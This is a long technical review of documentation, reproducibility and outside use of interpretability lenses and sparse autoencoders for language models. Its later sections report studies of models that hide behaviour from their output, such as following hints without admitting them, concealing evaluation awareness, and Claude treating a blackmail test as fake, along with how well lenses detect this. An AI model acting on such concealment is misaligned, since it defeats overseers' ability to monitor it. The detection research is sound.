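Most models on the hub have far less documentation than this. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models and found cards for 67 per cent of them, with a median length of about 238 words. They also traced which models derive from which, and found that cards tend to get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text with each generation.

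How often makers name their data depends heavily on which models a survey includes. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.92 million models and found training datasets in the metadata of 7.1 per cent and a base model in 29.6 per cent. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) covered 97,940 models, all with more than 100 downloads, using a tool that collects each model's documentation into a standard record. The tool found datasets for 39 per cent, settings such as learning rates for 25 per cent, limitations for 17 per cent and a licence for 73 per cent.

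Some of these figures reflect the tool as well as the cards. The tool found no intended use or evaluation metric for any of the 97,940 models, but Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found an evaluation section on 15 per cent of 32,111 cards from 2022. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction may affect which fields appear. The figure for limitations is more credible, because Liang and colleagues used a different method and got almost the same result, 17 per cent. Liang and colleagues also found a training section on 74 per cent of cards, so makers were much more likely to describe how they built a model than where it fails. In a sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that makers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth.

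None of these surveys reports separate figures for interpretability tools. Five of the six lens cards compared here name their corpus, well above the rate for models in general. But these six cards were chosen for comparison and aren't a representative sample. Lens makers may also find it easier to name a corpus, because they usually take a few hundred passages from one public collection.

Lu, Qian and Jin (2026), in *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, studied the closest case to lenses, which is compressed models, adapters and other files that depend on another model. In May 2026, 53.5 per cent of 191,375 such repositories named the model they came from. The researchers propose a minimum record of seven fields: the kind of object, the form of the files, the relation to a paper, the relation to the original model, the strength of the evidence for that relation, the contents of the release, and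 the licence. This record would help people find and cite a lens if its list of relations included "reads this model". It doesn't cover which layer to read or how to normalise, so lenses also need their own fields.

### Who should write the record

Writing a good card takes time. For an experiment, one of Liang's co-authors, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models, averaging 40 minutes each. At that rate, cards for the 36 models that Neuronpedia covered in July 2026 would take 24 hours. For a volunteer whose laptop fits a lens overnight, writing the card could take more effort than fitting the lens. The reward is also small. The experiment's new cards were associated with a moderate rise in downloads, but the hub doesn't track downloads for many lenses, so their makers wouldn't see any rise.

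Most of the work of filling in a card can be automated, because the fitting code already has the information. In the specimen card, a person has to write only the known failures and the licence, and choose the test sentence. A program could fill in everything else during the fit and the tests. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* already does this by storing the model's name, target layer, skipped positions, number of prompts, dataset, configuration and exact code version in each Jacobian lens file. Miru's software also saves details of the model, tokenizer, corpus and convergence in the lens file, and ktangri's publishing script writes the lens's catalogue entry.

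Automation seems to make people document more. Liang and colleagues found that model-building tools had generated about 85 per cent of the environmental impact sections on the hub. Only 2 per cent of cards had such a section, but that share was growing, while most other sections were becoming less common.

A record made during the fit is also more reliable than one written from memory. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that the log of a training run is the only authoritative account of it, because training isn't exactly repeatable. This applies fully to SAEs but less to a Jacobian lens. Someone can guess the lens's settings and check them by refitting and comparing the matrices, though each guess may take hours of computing.

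A language model could instead write the card afterwards. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tried this on 48 popular models and compared the results with the human-written cards. About 54 per cent of the generated cards were entirely correct, and the others typically had an error in one section. Quality depended mainly on whether the model had a paper, and configuration files made little difference. The method is therefore poorly suited to volunteers' lenses, which rarely have their own paper. A language model given Anthropic's paper might report that a lens was fitted on 1,000 prompts when it was fitted on 16. Using a language model to turn an existing record into readable text would be safer.

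An automatic record contains what the program receives, so a model loaded from a local folder may appear as a folder name, as in *DAPO Math Jacobian matrices*. A hash of the weights would at least let others check whether they have the same model. Programs also fill fields with placeholders. In the survey by Erfan and colleagues, nearly every record had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than a placeholder. For a lens, the entry "unknown" is better than a plausible default because it shows that someone has to fill it in.

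Where the record is stored also matters. The sample code for *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* turns off PyTorch's restricted loading mode to open the file, so users who follow it risk running harmful code just to learn how the maker fitted the lens. Storing the record in a safetensors header or a small text file avoids this, and the publishing script can copy the same entries to the card.

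With such a script, a volunteer would need only a few minutes to write the rest, mostly about what the lens fails to show. Shared collections are best placed to make this normal. Neuronpedia, which asks for contributed lenses, could require the automatic record with every upload. People who use the standard code would have no extra work, and people with their own code would know which entries to supply.

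## Rebuilding a published lens from its card

A card with every recommended entry should let a stranger recompute the lens and compare the result with the published file. The two files will rarely match in every digit, so the stranger has to decide how close a match the purpose of the rebuild requires.

### What counts as the same lens

| What matches | Measure | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
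| The bytes | Hash of the file | Nothing |
| The matrices, nearly | Relative difference or subspace overlap | Rounding, or the sample of texts |
| The top words | Share of the top $k$ words in common | Scores, and words further down the list |
| The study's conclusion | Change in the reported effect | Potentially every number in the lens |

A matching hash shows that the rebuilt lens is identical to the published one, but a different hash is only weak evidence of a problem. The Qwen2.5 lens in one of the *jspace lenses* repositories stores metadata in the same file as the matrices, so changing one metadata entry would change the hash even if the matrices were identical. Makers can avoid this by hashing the matrices alone.

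For two matrices $J$ and $J'$ on the same scale, the relative difference is

$$D = \frac{\lVert J'-J\rVert_F}{\lVert J\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Many makers report a cosine similarity $c$ instead. If the matrices are equally large, $D=\sqrt{2(1-c)}$, so similarities that look almost perfect can correspond to noticeable differences. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports a similarity of 0.9991 between two Huginn lenses aimed at different passes and treats them as interchangeable. They still differ by about 4 per cent.

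Subspace overlap suits tools that keep only a few directions. *JLD*, the method for comparing images, keeps the 64 directions, out of 384, that most affect the vision model's output. If the columns of $U$ and $\tilde U$ are the $k$ directions from two fits, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert U^\top \tilde U\rVert_F^2}{k}.$$

The measure is 1 for identical subspaces and averages 0.17 for random subspaces of this size. It ignores rotations within the subspace, which is right for *JLD* because its distances don't change under such rotations. It would be too lenient for a lens that assigns a word to each direction.

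Checking whether a rebuilt lens gives the same top words as the published one requires a fixed set of activations and a standard for comparison. When He and colleagues fitted two lenses on different texts in the same language, the top word differed on 1 to 10 per cent of prompts. A lens rebuilt on new texts from the right corpus should differ from the published one about as often.

A study's conclusion can hold despite much larger differences. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* used the same lens with two methods of listing the words in an activation. Of all the words the two methods listed, on average only 7 to 24 per cent appeared on both lists. Yet all but two of the conclusions about where in the models such words appear held under both methods.

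Some conclusions don't depend on the lens because they use only the model's answers. In the Minerva-7B study, Davide and Collovà found that the model repeated a falsehood for 18 of 25 facts when the question took it for granted, and for one to four when the prompt stated it openly. The count of 25 hidden true answers does depend on the lens. It could change if the lens is rebuilt, because five of those answers ranked between sixth and tenth and the cut-off was ten.

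### Rebuilding the Minerva lens

The record for the Minerva lens describes the texts unusually well. Davide and Collovà name the dataset (`wikimedia/wikipedia`), the dump (Italian, 1 November 2023), the sample size (1,000 sequences), the random seed (0) and the sampling buffer size (10,000 sequences). The fit used the first 100 sequences of the sample. Two weeks later, they rebuilt the sample on a different machine and it matched the original byte for byte, so they publish these parameters instead of the texts.

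The match covers only the corpus. Davide and Collovà don't report fitting a second lens on the same texts, so we don't know how closely two such lenses would agree. Someone who tried this would have the right texts and most of the software versions, including the exact commit of Anthropic's code. The settings table doesn't give the model's revision, the passage length, the skipped positions or the number format of the weights. The code's defaults may supply the passage length and skipped positions. The number format is harder to infer, because users usually choose it in their own loading script.

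Rebuilding from other cards would run into problems earlier. A rebuilder using Neuronpedia's card needs the configuration files from the start. The script on the *jacobian lens* card gets its 100 prompts from the function `load_wikitext_prompts`, which contains the selection rule. If that function has since changed, the script will run on different passages without raising an error. A card that names only a corpus, such as WikiText-103, gives a rebuilder enough information to produce an independent fit but not a copy.

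A dataset can also move or disappear from the hub. The date of a Wikipedia dump makes it easier to find another copy, but turning the dump into plain text involves many small choices, so the other copy may not match. A one-line hash of the prepared texts on the card would show whether a replacement is identical.

Old models can be difficult to run with new software. The code for the looped models Ouro and Huginn was written for version 4 of the Transformers library. To load the models in version 5, the researchers had to patch it in three places for Ouro and one for Huginn. Huginn can also go wrong in two ways without producing an error message. If a user gives the number of passes in the obvious way, the model runs them without tracking derivatives, and every Jacobian through the loop is zero. The model starts each run from a new random state, so the rebuilder has to fix a seed.

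The original file is worth keeping even when the card is complete, because comparing a rebuilt lens with the published one may be the only way to notice a mistake, as with *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*.

### Rounding, hardware and merging

Computers round after each operation, so the order of a sum can affect the result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers just above 256 are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 256 and then adding another 1 gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders, which is enough to change a file's hash. Running averages usually use 32 bits, which makes the effect there much smaller.

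The format of the model's weights can matter more. According to the card for *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, the fit used 4-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic and a 32-bit running total. A rebuild from 16-bit weights would measure the derivatives of a slightly different model.

Numerical precision also affects the checks on a rebuilt lens. The finite-difference test in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* needed 64-bit numbers to avoid large rounding errors.

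Merging partial fits in a different order usually has little effect. The order makes no difference with two parts, as for Inkling, because $a+b$ equals $b+a$ even after rounding, but with three or more it can change the last digits. Inkling's maker compared the merged lens with the weighted average of its parts and found a discrepancy of at most $3.1\times10^{-5}$. A much larger discrepancy would suggest a mistake, such as a missing part or equal weights for parts of unequal size.

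### How close independent fits come

A rebuilder who can't recover the exact texts needs to know how much two correct fits normally differ. For separate samples of $n_1$ and $n_2$ texts from the same corpus,

$$D \approx s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}},$$

where $s$, as before, is the typical relative distance of one prompt's matrix from the average. The two Olmo fits on 25 texts each had a similarity of 0.987, which makes $D$ about 0.16 and $s$ about 0.57. At that rate, two fits on 100 texts each would differ by about 8 per cent, and two fits on 1,000 each by about 2.5 per cent. A rebuild on 100 new texts that differed from a 100-text original by 30 per cent would therefore probably have a wrong setting. These figures come from one model, and early layers can vary more.

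If one sample contains the other, the difference is smaller:

$$D \approx s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}-\frac{1}{n_2}}, \qquad n_1<n_2.$$

Davide and Collovà plan to refit their lens on all 1,000 sequences, which include the original 100. If Minerva behaves like Olmo, the new matrices should differ from the old ones by about 5 per cent.

*JLD* reports measured overlaps, though for a vision model. It fits one lens on 100 photographs, then splits them into two halves and fits each half with two seeds. The four half-set lenses overlapped with the full one by 0.935 to 0.963. These figures overstate the agreement between independent fits, because the full set contains each half. By the formulas above, the halves should differ from each other by about twice as much as either differs from the full fit. A 25-photograph fit should differ from the full one by almost that much, and its overlap with the full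 one was 0.916, so the overlap between the halves is probably around 0.9.

The researchers also refitted the lens twice, with new crops of the photographs and new probes, the random vectors used to estimate the matrix. The matrices differed from the released one by 8.4 per cent, and the overlap was 0.962. Each lens captured all but at most 0.35 per cent of the sensitivity that the other did. Individual directions can change places between fits while the space they span stays almost the same.

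Changing the target layer had a much larger effect than changing the photographs. When the lens targeted the next block instead of the final output, the overlap fell to 0.510, and the method's average correlation with human ratings on two datasets fell from 0.913 to about 0.88. A lens fitted on only ten photographs had an overlap of 0.877, but its correlations changed by less than 0.002. *JLD* recommends using overlap to compare independent fits. It also advises saving the list of images and the random seed, but its results suggest that recording the target layer is even more important.

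*JLence* rebuilds the Jacobian lens without the original matrices. It was written from scratch, starting from a blog post that had no public code, and reports reproducing five of six main findings. One of the five is only that the code passes its checks. The other four are about the models, and some of the numbers are close to the post's. For example, the two lenses agreed with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 10.7 and 2.7 per cent of the time at layer 19, while the post reported 10 and 3 per cent at layer 20.

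Other numbers depended on the texts used for averaging. When *JLence* asked the same Qwen model what it was afraid of, the lens showed the Chinese word for "unknown" with a probability of about 0.4 to 0.7. The higher values came from averaging over Wikipedia and the lower ones from a small set of texts. The top word was the same in both cases, but a claim about its exact probability would not have held for both.

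*JLence* failed to reproduce one finding, that removing the lens's directions harms reasoning in particular. It attributes this to its smaller models, but it also chose the directions by a simpler method than Anthropic's, so either difference could explain the failure.

### Sparse autoencoders and the random seed

A Jacobian lens settles towards one average as prompts are added. The probe in the Minerva study is also repeatable, because it is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which has a single best solution. Anyone with the same 640 prompts and settings should get almost the same probe. A sparse autoencoder, however, has many solutions of similar quality, and the random starting weights influence which one training finds.

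Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same texts in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in another to maximise total similarity, once using the directions that detect features and once using the directions that rebuild the activation. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs for Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

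A feature with a convincing label may not reappear in a second SAE. One feature in a Pythia SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the second SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

How closely SAEs from different training runs agree depends heavily on how they are designed and trained. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement with larger dictionaries and more with longer training. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features also agreed less than older designs that penalise total activity. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an SAE with only 15 features five times, and on average 93.3 per cent of the features matched between runs.

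In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs for GPT-2 to find out which features reappear across training runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably in part because Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and matched features only by the directions that rebuild the activation.

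| Source | Model | Features per SAE | Average match across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30 per cent |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42 per cent |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75 per cent |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B | 15 | 93.3 per cent |

The average was 75 per cent, but many GPT-2 features came back in nearly every run and a smaller group almost never did. Removing these unstable features damaged the SAE's reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. As a group, though, they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so the seed seems to affect mainly how an SAE divides that part into features.

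Fixing the seed may not be enough to reproduce an SAE's features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on 50 million came close to the full SAEs in reconstruction, but by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, only 29 per cent of the features matched for one design and 47 per cent for another. In two of the three example pairs in the paper, the matching features have the same index in both SAEs. This suggests that the runs started from the same random weights and still learned different features.

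Someone with the seed, the data and its order could in principle repeat the training exactly, but on different hardware, rounding differences would affect each training step and could grow over a long run. A paper about feature 1,234 therefore has to identify the published file, preferably with its hash, and anyone who follows up on that feature needs the same file. A newly trained SAE can still test a claim about how well SAEs reconstruct a model's activations. Publishers could also train a few extra copies with different seeds and list which features reappear, so that users know which ones depend on the seed.

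### When to refit and when to download

For a small model, fitting a new Jacobian lens can take less time than vetting a published one. Someone who downloads a lens has to confirm the checkpoint, the layer numbering, the texts used to fit it and how it was tested, while a rough fit for a model of 1.5 billion parameters takes minutes on a laptop. Fitting a new lens also lets the user choose texts that suit the question. Comparing the new lens with a published one can still help catch mistakes in the new one.

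At the other extreme, each half of Inkling's lens took 18.6 hours on eight H200 GPUs, or about 300 GPU-hours for both halves. Most users couldn't repeat that fit, but they could check part of it. Each backward pass in this fit produces 64 of the 6,144 rows at every layer, so recomputing 64 rows over all 250 prompts would take about 3 GPU-hours. With the exact prompts, those rows should match the file except for rounding. Using the wrong texts, target or layer numbering would cause a mismatch. This check could miss damage elsewhere in the file, but a hash from the maker would catch any that occurred after the upload.

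Readers can sometimes check a paper's arithmetic without fitting or running anything. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* comes with its raw readings and 232 automated checks that compare the paper's numbers with the data. For four groups of experiments, some of the files contain only totals, so the checks can confirm that the paper quotes those totals correctly but can't recompute them.

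Researchers need the shared file to repeat a paper's exact ranks, to refer to an SAE's features, or to use any tool whose fitting texts are private. Refitting on new texts is a better test of whether a finding about the model is true than reusing the file, because a fault in a shared file affects every study that uses it.

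## What outside researchers have done with shared lenses

By autumn 2026, researchers outside Anthropic had used Jacobian lenses to study agents that give in to a majority, to steer agents through computer tasks, to compare a model's assistant persona across 31 languages, and to look for models that recognise a test without mentioning it in their output. Some downloaded a lens and others fitted their own. *Silent Dissent* did both and reports its failures in as much detail as its successes, so it is the best source on how useful a downloaded lens is.

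### Agents that give in to a majority

In a multi-agent debate, several language models exchange answers until they agree. When one drops a correct answer, the others may have persuaded it, or it may only be repeating what they say. *Silent Dissent* tries to distinguish these cases by using a lens to read the model's internal activations.

Each question takes two steps to answer. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Spain is the bridge, and it appears nowhere in the transcript. The model first answers alone. Then three scripted peers give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and a moderator asks the model to answer again. The researchers apply the lens at the last token before this second answer. They count how often the bridge is among the lens's top 100 words and subtract the figure for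 an unrelated bridge.

The team chose the bridge because reading the answer itself had failed. In an earlier design with multiple-choice questions, they looked at the point where an agent stated its answer and tried to find the letter it preferred. As a check, a coordinator told agents to report a particular letter whatever they thought. The agent's own letter ranked first in none of 1,000 cases. Because the method missed a disagreement the team knew was there, it couldn't show that agents sincerely agreed, and the team dropped the design.

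The facts come from a collection of 45,595 two-step statements. Each model answered both steps and their combination correctly for only 3 to 9 per cent of them. The team split these facts by bridge, so that no bridge used to choose settings appeared in the test. Before running the test, the team committed a file listing the layers, question categories and hypotheses for each model.

| Model | Lens | Gave in | Bridge score, Jacobian lens | Bridge score, logit lens | Gave in, first answer hidden | Jacobian lens score, first answer hidden |
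|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Downloaded | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Downloaded | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | Own fit | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Downloaded | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 71% | 0.25 |

The scores are for agents that gave in to the majority. In three of the four models, these agents still represented the original bridge while stating the majority's answer. The highest score, 0.85, comes from only 54 agents, because Qwen3.5-4B agents rarely gave in.

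The agent's first answer was still in the transcript, so the model might have worked back from Madrid to Spain. To test this, the team replaced the first answer with "(answer submitted)". The bridge then appeared in all four models, including Llama, so a model can compute it from the question alone. Hiding the answer also changed how often agents gave in, most of all for Qwen3.5-4B.

The table makes the comparison between the two lenses look more clear-cut than it is. The team's first rule for choosing layers kept those where the Jacobian lens read the bridge well. For Qwen3.6-27B, that left only layer 62 of 64, where both lenses do equally well. The team therefore wrote a second rule, which picks layers where the Jacobian lens is well ahead on the development data, and used it for Qwen3.6-27B and Llama. Part of the Jacobian lens's advantage on those two models therefore comes from how the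 layers were chosen. Gemma is the fairer test, because the team chose its layers with the first rule and had predicted in writing that the lenses would not differ. But Gemma is also the model for which the team used its own lens, and the downloaded one gave a much smaller advantage.

The score also depends on the cut-off. If only the top ten words count, it falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other three models, so someone who downloaded the same files and looked only at those words would have missed most of the effect. Without a cut-off, the logit lens also ranks the original bridge above the unrelated one, about as clearly as the Jacobian lens on Qwen3.6-27B and slightly more clearly on Gemma.

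The team ran an exploratory test of whether the models would act on the bridge, since reading it doesn't show this. They added the bridge's direction to the activations of agents that had given in. At the best strength, this restored the original answer in 41 per cent of cases on Qwen3.5-4B and 19 per cent on Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8 and 9 per cent for an unrelated bridge. Adding the bridge's direction had no effect on Gemma or Llama, although adding the direction of the answer itself worked on all four models. The team picked the best strength after seeing the results, which inflates the figures for the two Qwen models.

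### What didn't work

Agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind the peers' answer, which would be Italy if the peers said Rome. The researchers don't conclude from this that the agents had worked out the majority's reasoning, because most answers in the categories other than capitals fit many bridges. Capitals are the only category where the answer determines the bridge. No agents from three of the models gave in on capitals, and the 14 Qwen3.6-27B agents that did scored only 0.02 above the baseline.

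In a control on the development data, a coordinator required agents that had just answered a question correctly to state the wrong answer, whatever they believed. The score for the original bridge fell to 0.25 on Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less on the other models. An agent that only has to repeat an answer may not compute its own, so a score near zero isn't evidence that it changed its mind.

The team also tried to use the lens to improve debates. Three copies of a model debated freely, and the researchers counted the candidate answer the lens ranked highest in each copy as that copy's "latent vote". After the first round, the majority vote from stated answers was at least as accurate as the one from latent votes on every model, for example 0.78 against 0.70 on Qwen3.6-27B. The lens readings can identify some agents that are only going along with the group, but counting those readings as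 votes did not make the group more accurate.

### What the downloaded files saved

The team used Neuronpedia's files instead of doing three of its four main fits itself. The largest of those three would have been for Qwen3.6-27B. Fitting a lens for a model a third of that size took He and colleagues about 11 GPU-hours per 100 texts, so a fit on 100 texts for Qwen3.6-27B would probably have taken more than 30 GPU-hours.

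But the files didn't specify which layers to read, and the choice varied a lot between models. The team settled on layers 52 to 55 of 64 for Qwen3.6-27B and layers 17 to 23 of 32 for Llama. It also had to choose the cut-off, the categories and the checks on its own data. Its first cut-off, the top ten words, selected no layers on Qwen3.5-4B. The team also refitted the Gemma lens, and it refitted the Qwen3.5-4B and Llama lenses to see whether the results depended on the fitting texts. Most of the study's work would have been the same if the team had fitted every lens itself.

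### Other studies and the files they name

In *REVEAL*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) relied more heavily on the shared files, using Neuronpedia's lenses for Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B-IT and GPT-OSS-20B in a method for steering agents. The method replays a stronger model's successful and failed attempts through a smaller model, matches similar moments, and turns the differences in activations into a steering direction. The lens helps match these moments by measuring how highly the words of a response rank just before the response begins.

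Steering raised Qwen's score on a set of command-line tasks from 30 to 35 out of 89. A simpler steering direction, built without matching moments, reached 32. The lens supplies one of the two measurements used to match moments, and two other measurements are then used to choose which matched pairs to keep. The lens's contribution to the three-task difference is therefore unknown and could be zero. The tasks used to build the direction also came from the test set.

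One of the paper's diagnostics suggests that the lens sometimes contributes very little. In GPT-OSS's early layers, the response's words had an average rank well above the middle of the vocabulary (0.71 on a scale where a random order gives 0.5). Yet only 0.0245 per cent of them were in the top 50, about the same as the 0.025 per cent expected from a random order of GPT-OSS's roughly 200,000 tokens. The high average may only mean that common words outrank rare ones whatever the input, which Du and colleagues acknowledge is possible. Scoring the same readings against a different response would show whether that is the case.

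In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) used a published direction to check their own method. For each of 31 languages, they computed the direction that separates Qwen3-32B's normal assistant behaviour from role-play, using only 30 roles and 50 questions to save work. Two runs of this smaller version had a cosine similarity of 0.969, which alone could show only that the method was repeatable. Other researchers had already published the English direction computed from a much larger set, and its similarity to the smaller version was 0.964, so using fewer roles and questions had barely changed the English direction.

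Their use of the Jacobian lens is harder to assess. They used it to put each language's direction into words, and the top word was "recommendations" or "policies" for 26 of the 31 languages. They take this as evidence that the directions still represent an assistant. The paper doesn't say who fitted the lens or on what texts. This matters more here than in most studies, since He and colleagues found that the language of the fitting texts can change a lens's top word. A lens fitted on English text might favour English words for all 31 directions. The broad conclusion would probably still hold, because a translated "recommendations" is still about assistance, but the directions might be less uniform than they appear.

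*Silent Dissent* records the revision of the lens files it used. Du and colleagues give the address of Neuronpedia's repository without a revision, and they don't say whether the Gemma lens was for the base or the instruction-tuned model. Yoo and colleagues also omit the revision when they cite the repository of a sparse autoencoder they downloaded. A reader could guess the missing revision from the paper's date and the repository's history, but only if the team downloaded the file shortly before publishing.

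Some outside researchers have also published lenses. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known quirk so that they can test methods for finding it. The team fitted a lens for each original model with Anthropic's code, and put the lenses on Hugging Face and its modified copy of the code on GitHub. The team read each organism with the original's lens and the organism's own unembedding, so that the Jacobian lens and the logit lens would agree exactly at the last layer. The same combination did badly on the carried digits in Olmo. Because the lenses are public, anyone who has the models can repeat the readings with the original's unembedding and see whether the results change.

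### The lens as a detector

Finding a suggestive word in one transcript is much easier than reliably detecting a hidden behaviour across many. The most direct test of whether a downloaded lens can do the latter is in a reader's comment under *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which deserves less weight than a paper. The commenter set the criteria for success in advance, then ran Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model organism that follows hints in its prompts without admitting it.

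On new data, the detector scored 0.746. The commenter doesn't name the measure, but it looks like the chance that a case with the hidden behaviour scores higher than one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. A simple baseline that only counts words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set, so the test didn't show that the lens was better than using the text alone.

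The commenter also reports that the lens raised no false alarms, based on a control that used the same questions without hints, each keeping the label of its hinted version. The lens scored 0.591, with an interval of 0.532 to 0.659, which the commenter calls chance. If chance means 0.5, that is wrong, because the whole interval lies above it. One possible harmless explanation is that models follow hints more often on hard questions, and the lens picks up difficulty even when there is no hint. In that case the lens wouldn't be falsely detecting hidden behaviour, but part of its 0.746 would come from the questions rather than the behaviour.

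The same comparison also weakens the commenter's finding that the signal survived when the model's written reasoning was removed. The score in that test was 0.620, within the range for the control without hints.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it takes a prompt for a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. Researchers can then use the sign to identify which prompts the model took for tests. They tried 22 ways of turning lens readings into a score, such as comparing the probability of words about evaluation with that of words about deployment.

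The best of the 22 had a median of 0.717 over four sets of prompts, where guessing would again score 0.5. It reached 0.821 on ordinary user conversations but only 0.516 on one set of test prompts. The best probe had a median of 0.661, and the best result from a language model trained to answer questions about activations was 0.632. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods is reliable. Even the lens's lead is doubtful, because its score was picked as the best of 22 after the results were known. On one set of prompts, the first word alone predicted the sign almost perfectly, so scores on that set mean little for any method.

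Two choices may have weakened the lens's results, though. The team applied a lens made for the original model to a heavily retrained one, and it averaged the readings over layers 24 to 58, a range taken from Anthropic's work on Claude. On the closely related Qwen3.6-27B, *Silent Dissent* selected only four layers. Its selection rule was unusually strict and its task was different, but averaging over 35 layers could still obscure a signal present in only a few of them.

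### An invited replication

Anthropic sent Neel Nanda a draft of its paper to review before publication. His group also fitted its own lens for Qwen 3.6 27B and repeated several of the experiments, so it tested the shared method rather than a shared lens file.

The fit used 25 passages of 128 tokens and targeted the second-to-last layer. A coding agent wrote most of a working implementation from the paper, though Nanda recommends checking such code carefully. The group also fitted a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, using four prompts, which took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. The lens seemed to do reasonably well, but the group didn't check it closely.

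The group got mixed results on the six kinds of prompt and also repeated some of the paper's broader experiments. Swapping concepts only weakly changed what Qwen reported thinking about. Telling the model to think about something was moderately successful at making that thing more prominent in the readings. Qwen's middle layers formed a less distinct block than Claude's, with two or three overlapping bands.

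The group also found that four Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary kept appearing in the lens's readings of ambiguous text, a result that wasn't in the paper. Each token stands for a whole phrase, with meanings like "what does it mean" and "this sentence". They appeared after lines of poetry and in crossword clues, puns and gibberish, but much less often in Wikipedia articles. Nanda calls them meta-tokens because they seem to describe what the model is doing rather than what the text is about.

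To test whether these tokens matter, the group pushed the model's activations away from the tokens' directions. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unmodified model explained the pun, while the modified model praised eggs as a nutritious breakfast. Across several such prompts, the modified model recognised the pun or poem less often. However, the group had chosen prompts where the meta-tokens were prominent. Pushing at a single position had no effect, and removing the directions instead of pushing against them had little effect. Nanda treats the finding as preliminary. Neuronpedia hosts a separately fitted lens for the same model, so anyone can at least check in a browser whether the four tokens appear.

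The review is enthusiastic about the paper's main scientific claim, that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory that the lens can partly read, but more reserved about practical use. Nanda expects the lens to be good for generating hypotheses about why a model did something strange, but much less good for confirming them, with many false positives. In one of Anthropic's case studies, the readings suggested that Claude had taken part of its input to be a prompt injection, an instruction planted by an attacker. Nanda wouldn't have thought of that explanation and counts it as strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses. The results from the commenter and from Donnelly and colleagues are consistent with this view, since in both the lens picked up something but did not work well enough as a detector. Nanda wants to build a lens for Google's Gemini models and use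 it in audits.

### What outsiders can check about Claude

Publishing the method let outside researchers scrutinize and modify it without needing Anthropic's permission. It made possible the GPT-2 tests in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* and the theoretical work by Ostrow and colleagues. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a modified lens that found more hidden concepts than the original on all but the smallest models tested.

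Publishing Claude's lens would do little to help outside researchers check the readings of Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They could inspect the lens's matrices but couldn't apply them without Claude's weights.

Tests on open models can't settle whether results on Claude are correct. When Nanda's group failed to reproduce the arithmetic and rhyme results on Qwen, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the original results were wrong. A successful replication would have left a similar doubt, since Qwen could work in a way that Claude doesn't.

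In an experiment where Claude has the opportunity to blackmail someone, the lens showed words about the scenario being fake. When Anthropic removed the directions for such words from the activations, Claude's behaviour changed. Nanda finds the readings persuasive but suspects that the removal may partly work by stopping Claude from writing those words, which would affect what it does next. A simple control would be to ban the words from the output and leave the activations alone. Anyone could run this control on an open model, but running it on Claude depends on Anthropic.

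A developer that keeps its weights private can still offer outsiders something.

| What the developer offers | What outsiders can do | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt sets | Run the same tests on open models | That the closed model gave the reported readings |
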